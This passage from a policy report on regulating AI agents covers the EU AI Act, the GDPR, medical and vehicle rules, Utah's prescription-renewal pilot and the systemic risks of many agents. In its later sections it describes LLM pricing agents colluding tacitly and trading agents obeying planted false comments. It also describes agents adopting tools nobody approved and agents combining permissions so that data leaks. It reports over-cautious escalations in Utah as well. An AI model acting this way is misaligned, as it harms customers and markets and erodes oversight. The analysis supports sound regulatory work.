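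The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, design it for human oversight, and make it appropriately accurate and robust. The provider usually assesses for itself whether it has met these requirements. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

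In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that this division leaves a gap. A provider must specify oversight measures for the deployer, but in their reading the deployer has no clear duty to implement complex ones. The gap may be smaller than they suggest, because the Act requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures and deployers to follow those instructions. If a provider's instructions call for a loan officer to review every refusal, a bank that skips the review could hardly claim to have followed them.

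Accuracy is harder to apply to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is correct, so nobody can calculate what percentage the agent got right.

### Dates

None of the rules for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that firms need to demonstrate compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

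| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those inside most agents |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, for example on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

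A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Agents may not keep the exemption for long. For example, a bank that replaces the model inside its mortgage agent in 2028 could well lose it.

### An agent whose user sets its purpose

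The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions cover them, but describes its thinking as "only preliminary". The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose before anyone uses it, which is difficult for a general-purpose agent because its purpose can change with every request.

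Suppose a bank licenses an agent for general office work. On Tuesday a recruiter asks it to rank 60 job applicants. Nobody has installed anything or changed any code, but the agent is now doing high-risk work. Who has the provider's duties depends on how the seller described the product:

- If the seller's advertising, contracts and instructions present the agent as suitable for almost anything, the draft guidelines treat it as high-risk from the start, and the seller is the provider. A line in the terms of service that excludes recruitment is not enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.
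- If the seller excluded recruitment clearly and consistently, the bank has changed the agent's purpose and may itself become the provider.

In general, a company whose product becomes high-risk in this way must help the new provider, including with technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, these duties do not apply if the company clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk uses. In the second case, one sentence from a recruiter could therefore make the bank responsible for assessing an agent that another company built, without that company's help. The bank's best protection is an ordinary autonomy limit, such as denying the agent access to applicants' files.

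Agents that choose their own tools cause a related problem. *Double Agents* (Browne, Capel and colleagues, 2026), a paper for European data protection officers, describes an agent that starts using a new tool because it has found that tool more efficient. A reviewer who doesn't know what is normal for the agent cannot easily tell whether to step in.

The new tool may also change the agent's legal status. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects either compliance or the system's purpose. Suppose the provider assessed the mortgage agent with three data sources, and the agent begins to consult a fourth that contains people's medical debts. That could be a substantial modification even though nobody decided to make it.

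*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This does not rule out every high-risk agent. A provider can list the permitted tools in its assessment, block all others with a checking program and log every use. The agent could then choose only between the assessed tools, and would lose some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful.

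Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more basic objection to Article 14. They argue that a kill switch requires someone to specify in advance what should trigger it, and that reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. In an unfamiliar situation, there may be no specified trigger and no safe earlier state. The objection about triggers is stronger against automatic switches than against a stop button, which a person can press for any reason. The objection about reversal is harder to answer when actions are irreversible. But Article 14 requires its five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could comply by not allowing the agent to take such actions.

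The speed of agents remains a problem for overseers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can do much of the oversight in advance, and that this is compatible with Article 14 as long as they can also inspect what the agent does. The FSB calls a similar approach "human in command". The paper suggests that deployers could have a duty to do this planning, which would require more of a bank than Gardhouse and colleagues find in the current text. No court has yet ruled on either reading.

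### Decisions made solely by software

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts some of what agents may do. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan.

A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

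Article 14 of the AI Act concerns how a system is built, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns individual decisions, whatever software makes them. Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it to decide whether to grant a loan. Article 22 may therefore still apply to a bank whose loan officer confirms 200 of an agent's refusals a day, at ten seconds each. The bank would have a stronger argument that it doesn't apply if its officers read the files and sometimes changed the outcome.

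The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms there can now automate most significant decisions if they provide similar safeguards, but face tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

Article 22 rarely matters for the invoice agent, because most suppliers are companies. But if the agent refuses to pay a self-employed cleaner who depends on the bank's business, the effect on the cleaner could be significant.

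### Medical devices

Medical regulators approve software for a stated use. In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker states this intended use and gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the software is safe and effective for that use. FDA clearance for a program to look for tumours in mammograms does not cover looking for them in lung scans.

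The maker must normally return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the maker agree on certain changes with the FDA beforehand in a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it, and what risks it brings. For example, a plan might let the maker retrain the mammogram program on images from a new scanner, provided that it still finds at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a fixed set of test images.

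Such a plan suits a model that its maker retrains twice a year, but it suits an agent less well because an agent can behave in a new way without retraining, for instance by consulting a different database. The maker could list databases in the plan, but could not include a general permission to use whatever the agent finds helpful.

Whether software counts as a medical device under US law depends on what it is for, not on whether it is an agent. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals, as long as they can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but an agent that deals directly with patients and acts without a professional still does not qualify.

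The states decide who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs. An agent that prescribes therefore has to satisfy both federal and state rules, and a state can waive only its own.

### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewal

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI agent made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. The state's AI office suspended some of the usual rules for the trial under an agreement with the company. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the agent may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the trial excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injections.

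The agent can only renew what a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time (Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). A renewal runs as follows:

1. The patient confirms their identity and that they are in Utah.
2. The agent asks about their prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).
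3. It looks for warning signs, such as a new drug that interacts with the old one.
4. If it finds none, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Pharmacists see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a doctor themselves, according to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems. Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report comparing the agent's decisions with the doctors'.

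Utah's prescription renewal pilot reduces human review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks it afterwards (Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). Becker's Hospital Review instead reports that the first stage requires 250 reviews for each class of drug. Under that rule, a list of 20 classes would require 5,000 reviews, and a good record with blood pressure tablets would not reduce the review of antidepressant renewals.

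The state published results from the first five months in May. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. It escalated the other 28 per cent, and the doctors considered 69 per cent of these escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious, according to TechTarget. For every 100 requests, that gives approximately:

| | Doctor saw no need for more | Doctor wanted to look further | Total |
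|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| Agent escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |

The doctors wanted to look further at about 26 in every 100 requests, but the agent had escalated only 19 of those 26. It therefore missed about a quarter of the cases that the doctors thought needed a doctor. The 91 per cent figure does not show this because it is calculated only from the agent's recommendations to renew.

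A missed case was not necessarily dangerous. In some cases, the doctor only wanted a recent laboratory result. During the first stage, the doctor could ask for it before the patient received the drug, but in the second stage the patient may already have a 90-day supply.

The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The doctors also judged each case on the information the agent had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a recent fall, they might not have known to ask either.

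The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the trial should require access to a patient's existing health records, which could show, for example, that the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the original prescription. It compares this advantage with normal practice, in which doctors often renew prescriptions with incomplete information too.

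Utah's arrangements limit the agent's actions more tightly than any other example in this area, but the state set them up without involving some of the people who usually regulate prescribing. The clinicians in charge of medical licensing say the trial blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). Federal regulation has received less attention. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company tries "not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side".

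### The operating domain of a vehicle

Regulators approve an automated vehicle for a particular "operational design domain", the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself. These can include the type of road, speed, weather, time of day and geographical area. Approval depends on such conditions because a vehicle that is safe on a dry motorway might be dangerous on a snowy village street.

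UN Regulation No. 157 limits automated lane-keeping systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the maximum to 130 km/h. The car has to detect when it is about to leave these conditions and prompt the driver to take over.

A German law of 2021 allows driverless vehicles to drive only in areas that the authorities have approved. A person called the technical supervisor monitors them remotely. If a vehicle cannot pass an obstacle without breaking its rules, it puts itself in a minimal-risk condition and can propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor approves or rejects. The supervisor can also switch the vehicle off.

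The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to drive safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends it for. It also makes a company, rather than the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in 2027.

The EU's AI Act has little direct effect on vehicles. Article 2(2) leaves AI in products such as cars and aircraft mostly to the laws for those products, and the EU must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it updates those laws. A carmaker therefore looks to vehicle regulations, not directly to Article 14, for the kind of override it must provide. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group as cars and aircraft.

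An operating domain limits where a vehicle may drive but doesn't ensure that it drives well there. In 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian on a San Francisco street where it was allowed to drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

### Guidance for infrastructure

The six cyber agencies wrote their joint guidance partly for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published the Canadian edition as *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026).

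The agencies' general recommendation is stricter than their technical advice. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether the task is necessary at all. For example, if a water company's staff copy meter readings from one form to another, removing the second form is safer than giving the job to an agent.

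The guidance groups the dangers under five headings. At a water company, they might look like this:

| Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent that schedules repairs can also open valves |
| Design and configuration | A test agent has a connection to the live control system |
| Behaviour | An agent told to save electricity lets a reservoir run low |
| Structure | A fault in one agent passes to the others that rely on it |
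| Accountability | Nobody can establish which agent changed the pump settings |

Read literally, the recommendation would also rule out the invoice agent, because it handles bank details and moves money. The same document notes that agents increasingly support mission-critical systems, so some operators have already gone further than the agencies recommend. The guidance is not binding, and an operator that departs from it mainly needs to be able to explain why.

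The AI Act will be binding but covers less than the joint guidance. From December 2027, its high-risk rules will apply to safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The joint guidance covers both an agent that controls the amount of chlorine in drinking water and one that schedules meter readings. Under the Act, the first would probably count as a safety component, since a mistake could poison people. The second would not, even if an attacker could use its password to reach the control system.

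### What each sector fixes in advance

Every sector combines several kinds of limit but relies on one more than the others. Financial rules such as the Consumer Duty are the clearest example of limits on outcomes, because they let firms decide how to achieve those outcomes.

| What is fixed | Main example | With a general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The AI Act and medical devices | The user can change the use with a single request |
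| Place | Automated vehicles | The firm can limit which systems and data the agent reaches |
| Action | Utah's prescription trial | Software can block an action whatever the agent's purpose |
| Outcome | Financial rules on customers | The duty still applies, but often takes effect only after the harm |

A limit on use works well for the mammogram program, which can do only one task, and it lets a regulator demand evidence about that task. No maker could provide such evidence for every task an office agent might receive, so for these agents a stated purpose is more useful for allocating responsibility than for preventing harm.

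Limits on where a system may operate carry over better to AI agents. A sandbox or a list of approved systems is a kind of operating domain, and Singapore's framework for agents also starts by restricting what an agent can access. But software changes faster than roads do. A website that only displayed information on Monday may accept payments by Friday, so someone has to keep checking that the approved domain still matches the one that was assessed.

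Limits on actions carry over best, because a checking program can recognise a payment or a deletion regardless of why the agent proposed it. Utah's list is precise partly because renewing a prescription is a narrow job. A general-purpose agent would need a much longer list.

In the recruitment example, the bank could block the office agent from opening applicants' files or sending rejections. But if the recruiter pastes the 60 CVs into the conversation, the agent can rank them without doing either. Only the rules on use and outcome would then apply, and the bank might not learn of a breach until a rejected applicant complained.

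## How can agents that each obey their limits endanger a whole system?

The limits described so far apply to one agent or one firm at a time. A sector can still stop working even if every agent obeys its limits, because harm also depends on how many agents do the same thing at once and how other agents respond. Economists call this systemic risk. It can arise when firms depend on the same model or supplier, when their agents react alike, when an error passes from one agent to the next, or when agents act faster than people in different firms can coordinate.

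### Twenty banks and one shared model

Suppose twenty banks each use an agent to process customers' payments, and each agent fails on 1 per cent of days. If the banks use unrelated systems, the failures are independent, and the chance that a day passes without any failure is

0.99^20 = 82 per cent

If all twenty agents use the same model and every failure comes from a fault in that model, all twenty fail on the same 1 per cent of days.

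| | Independent failures | Fault in one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at each bank | 3.65 days a year | 3.65 days a year |
| At least one bank fails | About 66 days a year | 3.65 days a year |
| Three or more banks fail | About one day every three years | 3.65 days a year |
| All twenty fail | Practically never | 3.65 days a year |

The shared model causes fewer bad days, but they are much worse. When one bank fails, its customers may have an account elsewhere and other banks' payments still arrive, but when all twenty fail, customers have no working bank to turn to.

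A supervisor who inspects each bank separately finds a failure rate of 1 per cent at every bank in both cases. To notice the difference, the supervisor would have to compare the dates of the failures or ask which model each bank uses.

Real banks fall between these extremes. Even if only one in ten of each bank's failures came from the shared model, all twenty would fail together about once every three years. If the failures were independent, even half of the banks would fail on the same day less than once in a trillion years.

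Financial firms seem to depend on few suppliers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), members of this advisory group noted that agents typically rely on models and infrastructure from a few dominant providers. They also discussed disruption from model updates, which can reach many firms at once. At the group's June meeting, members heard that there are few alternatives for models and computing power (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). That finding came from a survey of the workshop leaders' own professional contacts, so it is only a rough guide.

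The best-known recent failure of this kind, which did not involve AI agents, came in July 2024, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers on the same day at airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) cites this failure in arguing that authorities should consider simultaneous disruption at several firms more likely than before.

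### Agents that react alike

Agents at different firms can act alike even when nothing has failed. They may copy one another or independently draw the same conclusion from the same news. Experimental results are reassuring about copying but more worrying about shared conclusions.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used four language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each participant received a private hint about an asset's value and could also see earlier trades. The models based their decisions on the hint 61 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models herded, meaning they ignored the hint and followed other traders, in 0 to 9 per cent of their decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the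 professionals.

The experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025 and gave each agent its own private information. If agents at twenty banks all read the same news service, they would have much less private information to rely on. Hansen and Lee leave the effect of many firms using similar models to other research.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied that effect. They split each trading decision into a part that moves the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. The remainders of different agents may cancel out, or they may push the price in the same direction. For N agents, the variance of the average remainder is

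(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second does not. With twenty uncorrelated agents, the variance is 5 per cent of a single agent's. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 52.5 per cent, and even a thousand agents with that correlation would only reduce it to about 50 per cent.

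Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The models' residuals were so similar that combining any number of models could remove only about half of the variance. More capable models behaved more alike, whether or not the same company had made them. The 21 pairs in this comparison come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

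In a simulated market for one asset, language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. Acting alike helped here because the agents had sound information.

The result reversed when every agent received the same eight false comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable model in the test, but only 42 per cent of its orders moved the price in the right direction. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience. Still, the agents' errors did not cancel out, because all the agents had read the same comments.

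### Agents that stop competing

Similar agents can also keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two shops each let an agent price a kettle anywhere between £20 and £40. Each agent finds that when it cuts its price, the other does too, so both settle at £35. Both agents are within their limits, but customers pay more than they would if the shops competed.

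*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning, it set higher prices.

Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations with one local rival, which found that profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A regulator who examined a single station's software could easily have missed this. Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, so twenty banks would be less likely to end up colluding than two petrol stations.

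In one laboratory test, reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), instructing the agents to avoid tacit collusion lowered prices almost to the cost of production. For this remedy to work, every firm would have to include the instruction, even though each firm earns more if none of them does.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

An error can also spread between agents that do different jobs. For example:

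1. An agent at a credit-data company misreads a manufacturer's accounts and records annual sales of £4 million instead of £40 million.
2. A bank's agent reads the record and cuts the manufacturer's overdraft, which it may do alone.
3. The manufacturer's payment agent is now short of cash and pays suppliers 30 days late.
4. The credit-data agent records the late payments, which seem to confirm that the manufacturer is in trouble.

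Only the first agent made a mistake. The others responded sensibly to what they had read, and by the fourth step there was real evidence of a problem that had not existed at the start.

More checks help if they fail independently. If an error has to pass four agents and each has a 50 per cent chance of catching it, about 6 per cent of errors get through. If all four use the same model and have the same blind spot, an error that gets past the first gets past them all, and 50 per cent get through. The actual rate is probably between these two figures. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

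Permissions can combine in a similar way. One agent may be allowed to read customers' files but not send email, and another to send email but not read the files. If the first passes a summary to the second, customers' data can leave the bank even though neither agent has exceeded its permissions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list this among six ways in which separately valid controls can fail when combined.

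*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes TwinMarket, a simulated market with up to 1,000 investor agents. Optimism spread among the agents and pushed up prices, and the higher prices seemed to justify the optimism. According to the survey, almost all studies that record messages between agents cover one firm or a simulated market, and none records coordination between firms in a live market.

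### Faster than people can coordinate

In the US "Flash Crash" of May 2010, share prices fell, wiping out nearly $1 trillion of market value, and largely recovered within the same hour. The trading programs involved were much simpler than today's agents.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a shock of similar size with AI agents in the market. They first measured how often three language models bought, sold or held a position of 300 shares under different conditions. Simulated agents then traded with the same frequencies while an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. The table gives the deepest fall in the price, averaged over 50 runs:

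| Agents in the market | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| 400 using GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.2% |
| 400 using Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.8% |
| 400 using DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.3% |
| 400 using DeepSeek V4 Flash, deciding every minute instead of every four | 35.9% |

The DeepSeek agents deepened the crash because they tended to sell when the price was falling and they had already lost money. The Luna agents made no difference because they did not trade on price changes alone. Faster decisions made the crash worse because more agents sold before the price could recover.

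A person watching any one of these agents would see it sell 300 shares, as its owner allows. The danger is visible only in the agents' combined sales. By the time 400 owners had shared what their agents sold, the price would have fallen and probably recovered.

Stop-losses, a common safety limit, made matters much worse in Wang and Saxena's simulation. A stop-loss sells an investor's shares once they have lost a set amount, such as 3 per cent. *Agentic Trading* (2026) had described simultaneous stop-loss sales as a plausible danger of agents with similar models. In the simulation, every stop-loss worked as intended, but the first sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, whose sales triggered still more. The price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

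A limit that stopped a losing agent from trading, instead of making it sell, kept the fall in the outside crash at 9.2 per cent. An automatic freeze on new orders after a sudden drop did the same, but it also halted 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour when nothing was wrong.

The simulated market resembled the market for a thinly traded share, in which selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 per cent. Many more agents would be needed to move a large company's shares as far. The simulation also assumes that all 400 agents use the same model.

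### Fair decisions that add up to discrimination

Systemic harm need not involve a crash. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 programs that decide on loans. Each program estimates how creditworthy an applicant is and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

The value of λ sets how cautious the program is. Estimates are less certain for people with a short credit history, such as young adults and recent immigrants. Suppose two applicants are equally creditworthy, with an estimate of 0.50 each, and the program approves any score of at least 0.30:

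| Caution (λ) | Long credit history (uncertainty 0.30) | Short credit history (uncertainty 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41, approved | 0.305, approved |
| 0.6 | 0.32, approved | 0.11, refused |

To pass a required fairness check, the 200 programs had to give the same decision to applicants with the same score, and they always did. But they also all received the same signal about losses on the loan portfolio, which made them more cautious over time. The average gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

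When a central monitor measured the gap and restricted the most cautious programs, the gap stayed at about 5 points. The simulated monitor always had the exact figure, but a real bank would have to estimate the gap, perhaps without knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

The result is partly due to a weak check. Comparing approval rates within a single program would probably have revealed the gap too, because each program became more cautious in the same way. A central monitor is more clearly necessary when each program handles too few applicants for that comparison. The Santander researchers acknowledge that the simulation does not estimate how often this happens in real lending.

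### Would a mix of models be safer?

Using different kinds of agents might steady a market, since some would buy while others sold, but experiments on variety have given mixed results. Gong argues that the models' effect on the whole system depends less on how intelligent they are than on how they are distributed, connected and governed.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents predict the price of an asset over 50 periods and rewarded accurate predictions. The price in each period depended on the agents' own predictions of the next one:

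price = (average prediction + 3) / 1.05

The asset's fundamental value is 60, and if everyone predicts a price of 60, the price is 60. If everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared overestimate almost comes true.

Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. When all six agents used the same model, the outcome was usually predictable. Some models produced a bubble every time, while with others, such as Gemini 3 Flash, the price stayed at 60. They then combined six different models, only two of which had formed bubbles on their own, and about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble.

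The steadier models had adapted to the others. In a market with five agents that chased rising prices, Gemini 3 Flash soon did the same, earning more than they did but making the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini also followed the trend, but more cautiously, and made the swings smaller. The effect of mixing agents therefore depends on how they differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that some differences between agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size could strengthen it because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

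Using several suppliers is still a good defence against an outage. If ten of the twenty banks used a different model, a fault in either model would stop only half of them. Using several suppliers is less reliable against shared mistakes, since capable models from different companies may make the same ones.

### How much agents trade today

Few professional traders have handed their decisions to agents, which is the strongest reason not to treat these simulations as forecasts. In June 2026, Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Bruce (2026) reported in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded in April that firms were not yet using agents in ways that posed systemic risk, but that this could change quickly.

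Amateur investors may be adopting trading agents faster. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with such agents by September. This figure does not include how much money the agents control or how many use the same model.

The Bank of England has also become more concerned. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, and that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms. The same month, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

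The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models act as portfolio managers in this market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The three institutions want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. As of late August 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had posted no results on its page.

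### Hospitals and power grids

Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether their results apply outside finance. They suggest medical billing as a possible case, arguing by analogy and without data. Hospitals' agents could all learn to describe treatments in the way that pays best, while insurers' agents all learn to refuse more claims.

Hospitals also face the risk of depending on a shared supplier, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. Herding is a danger only where one hospital's decisions affect another. A wrong diagnosis in Leeds does not change a patient's condition in Bristol, but both hospitals may buy drugs from the same manufacturer. Suppose 50 hospitals each use 100 vials of a drug a week, and the manufacturer can supply 5,500 a week. If their purchasing agents all read about a possible shortage and each order one extra week's stock, demand that week rises to 10,000 vials.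 This causes a real shortage, even though each order is small enough for an agent to place without human approval.

Power grids are more like markets, because what one user does immediately affects the others. They can also fail in cascades. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators did not realise that power lines were failing. The failures spread and cut off about 50 million people in the US and Canada. Because the fault was in conventional software, the blackout is evidence that grids can fail in cascades, but not that AI agents would cause such failures.

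Agents could also overload a grid by all reacting to a price change at the same time. If electricity becomes cheaper at midnight and 200,000 agents each switch on a 7-kilowatt car charger, demand jumps by 1,400 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Ordinary timers can cause the same problem, so since 2022 British rules have required new home chargers to include a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes.

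## Do present rules leave the system-wide risks unaddressed?

Critics of the present rules are partly right that regulators supervise firms and products one at a time, while some of the worst dangers come from many agents acting together. UK financial regulators already have powers over whole markets and over a few large suppliers, but these powers deal better with outages than with agents that all behave alike.

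### The dispute between Parliament and the Bank of England

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach. The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of the year. Critical third parties are suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once, and designation lets regulators oversee them directly.

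The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected the accusation on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank considered existing regulation flexible, focused on outcomes and effective. It cited a 2022 consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. That is evidence that the rules do not obstruct AI, but it does not show that they contain its risks.

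The Bank agreed that stress tests were useful but did not promise one devoted to AI. It planned instead to include AI scenarios in its broader tests and in cyber exercises. The Treasury was responsible for designating suppliers but had not yet designated any. Bruce reported that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but complained that the Treasury's powers were "sitting unused".

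### Breeden's speech in June

Breeden went further on 30 June, at a European Central Bank (ECB) forum in Portugal. AI was improving faster than before, and the spring's advances in finding security flaws had surprised the Bank. The speech covered three areas:

- **Cyber attacks** were the most immediate concern. Breeden asked whether firms needed stronger ways to recover, such as a completely separate backup system or an arrangement for one bank to take over another's basic functions.
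- **Trading agents** that respond alike could amplify volatility. The question for regulators was therefore also whether "the system can also observe and contain their resulting behaviours". Breeden suggested studying market-wide circuit breakers, and whether agents' goals could take account of public policy.
- **Payment agents** raised questions about how a customer consents to many transactions at once and who bears the loss from a mistaken one. Companies might also develop protocols that do not work with one another.

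Breeden concluded that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", that relying on a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed".

Reuters called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). The shift is real but modest. The Bank had already promised in April to keep its approach under review and to consider new guardrails. In June, Breeden named specific gaps the frameworks might have, but proposed no rule and gave no timetable.

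### Rules for one firm at a time

Most duties covering agents fall on individual firms, as the Consumer Duty does, or apply to individual products, as the EU's AI Act does. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents could make deposits move faster even when working as intended.

Suppose a bank has 500,000 customers with £8,000 each, or £4 billion in total. One customer in ten uses an agent that may move up to £10,000 to whichever bank pays the most interest. A rival raises its rate at lunchtime, and by evening

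50,000 × £8,000 = £400 million

has left the bank. That is 10 per cent of its deposits, although every agent kept to its limit and did what its owner wanted.

UK banks must already guard against this danger by holding enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. However, the standard calculation assumes that only 5 per cent of the most stable retail deposits will be withdrawn in that time, which would be £200 million here. Regulators chose that figure with human savers in mind. They could raise it without a new kind of rule, but banks would then have less money to lend.

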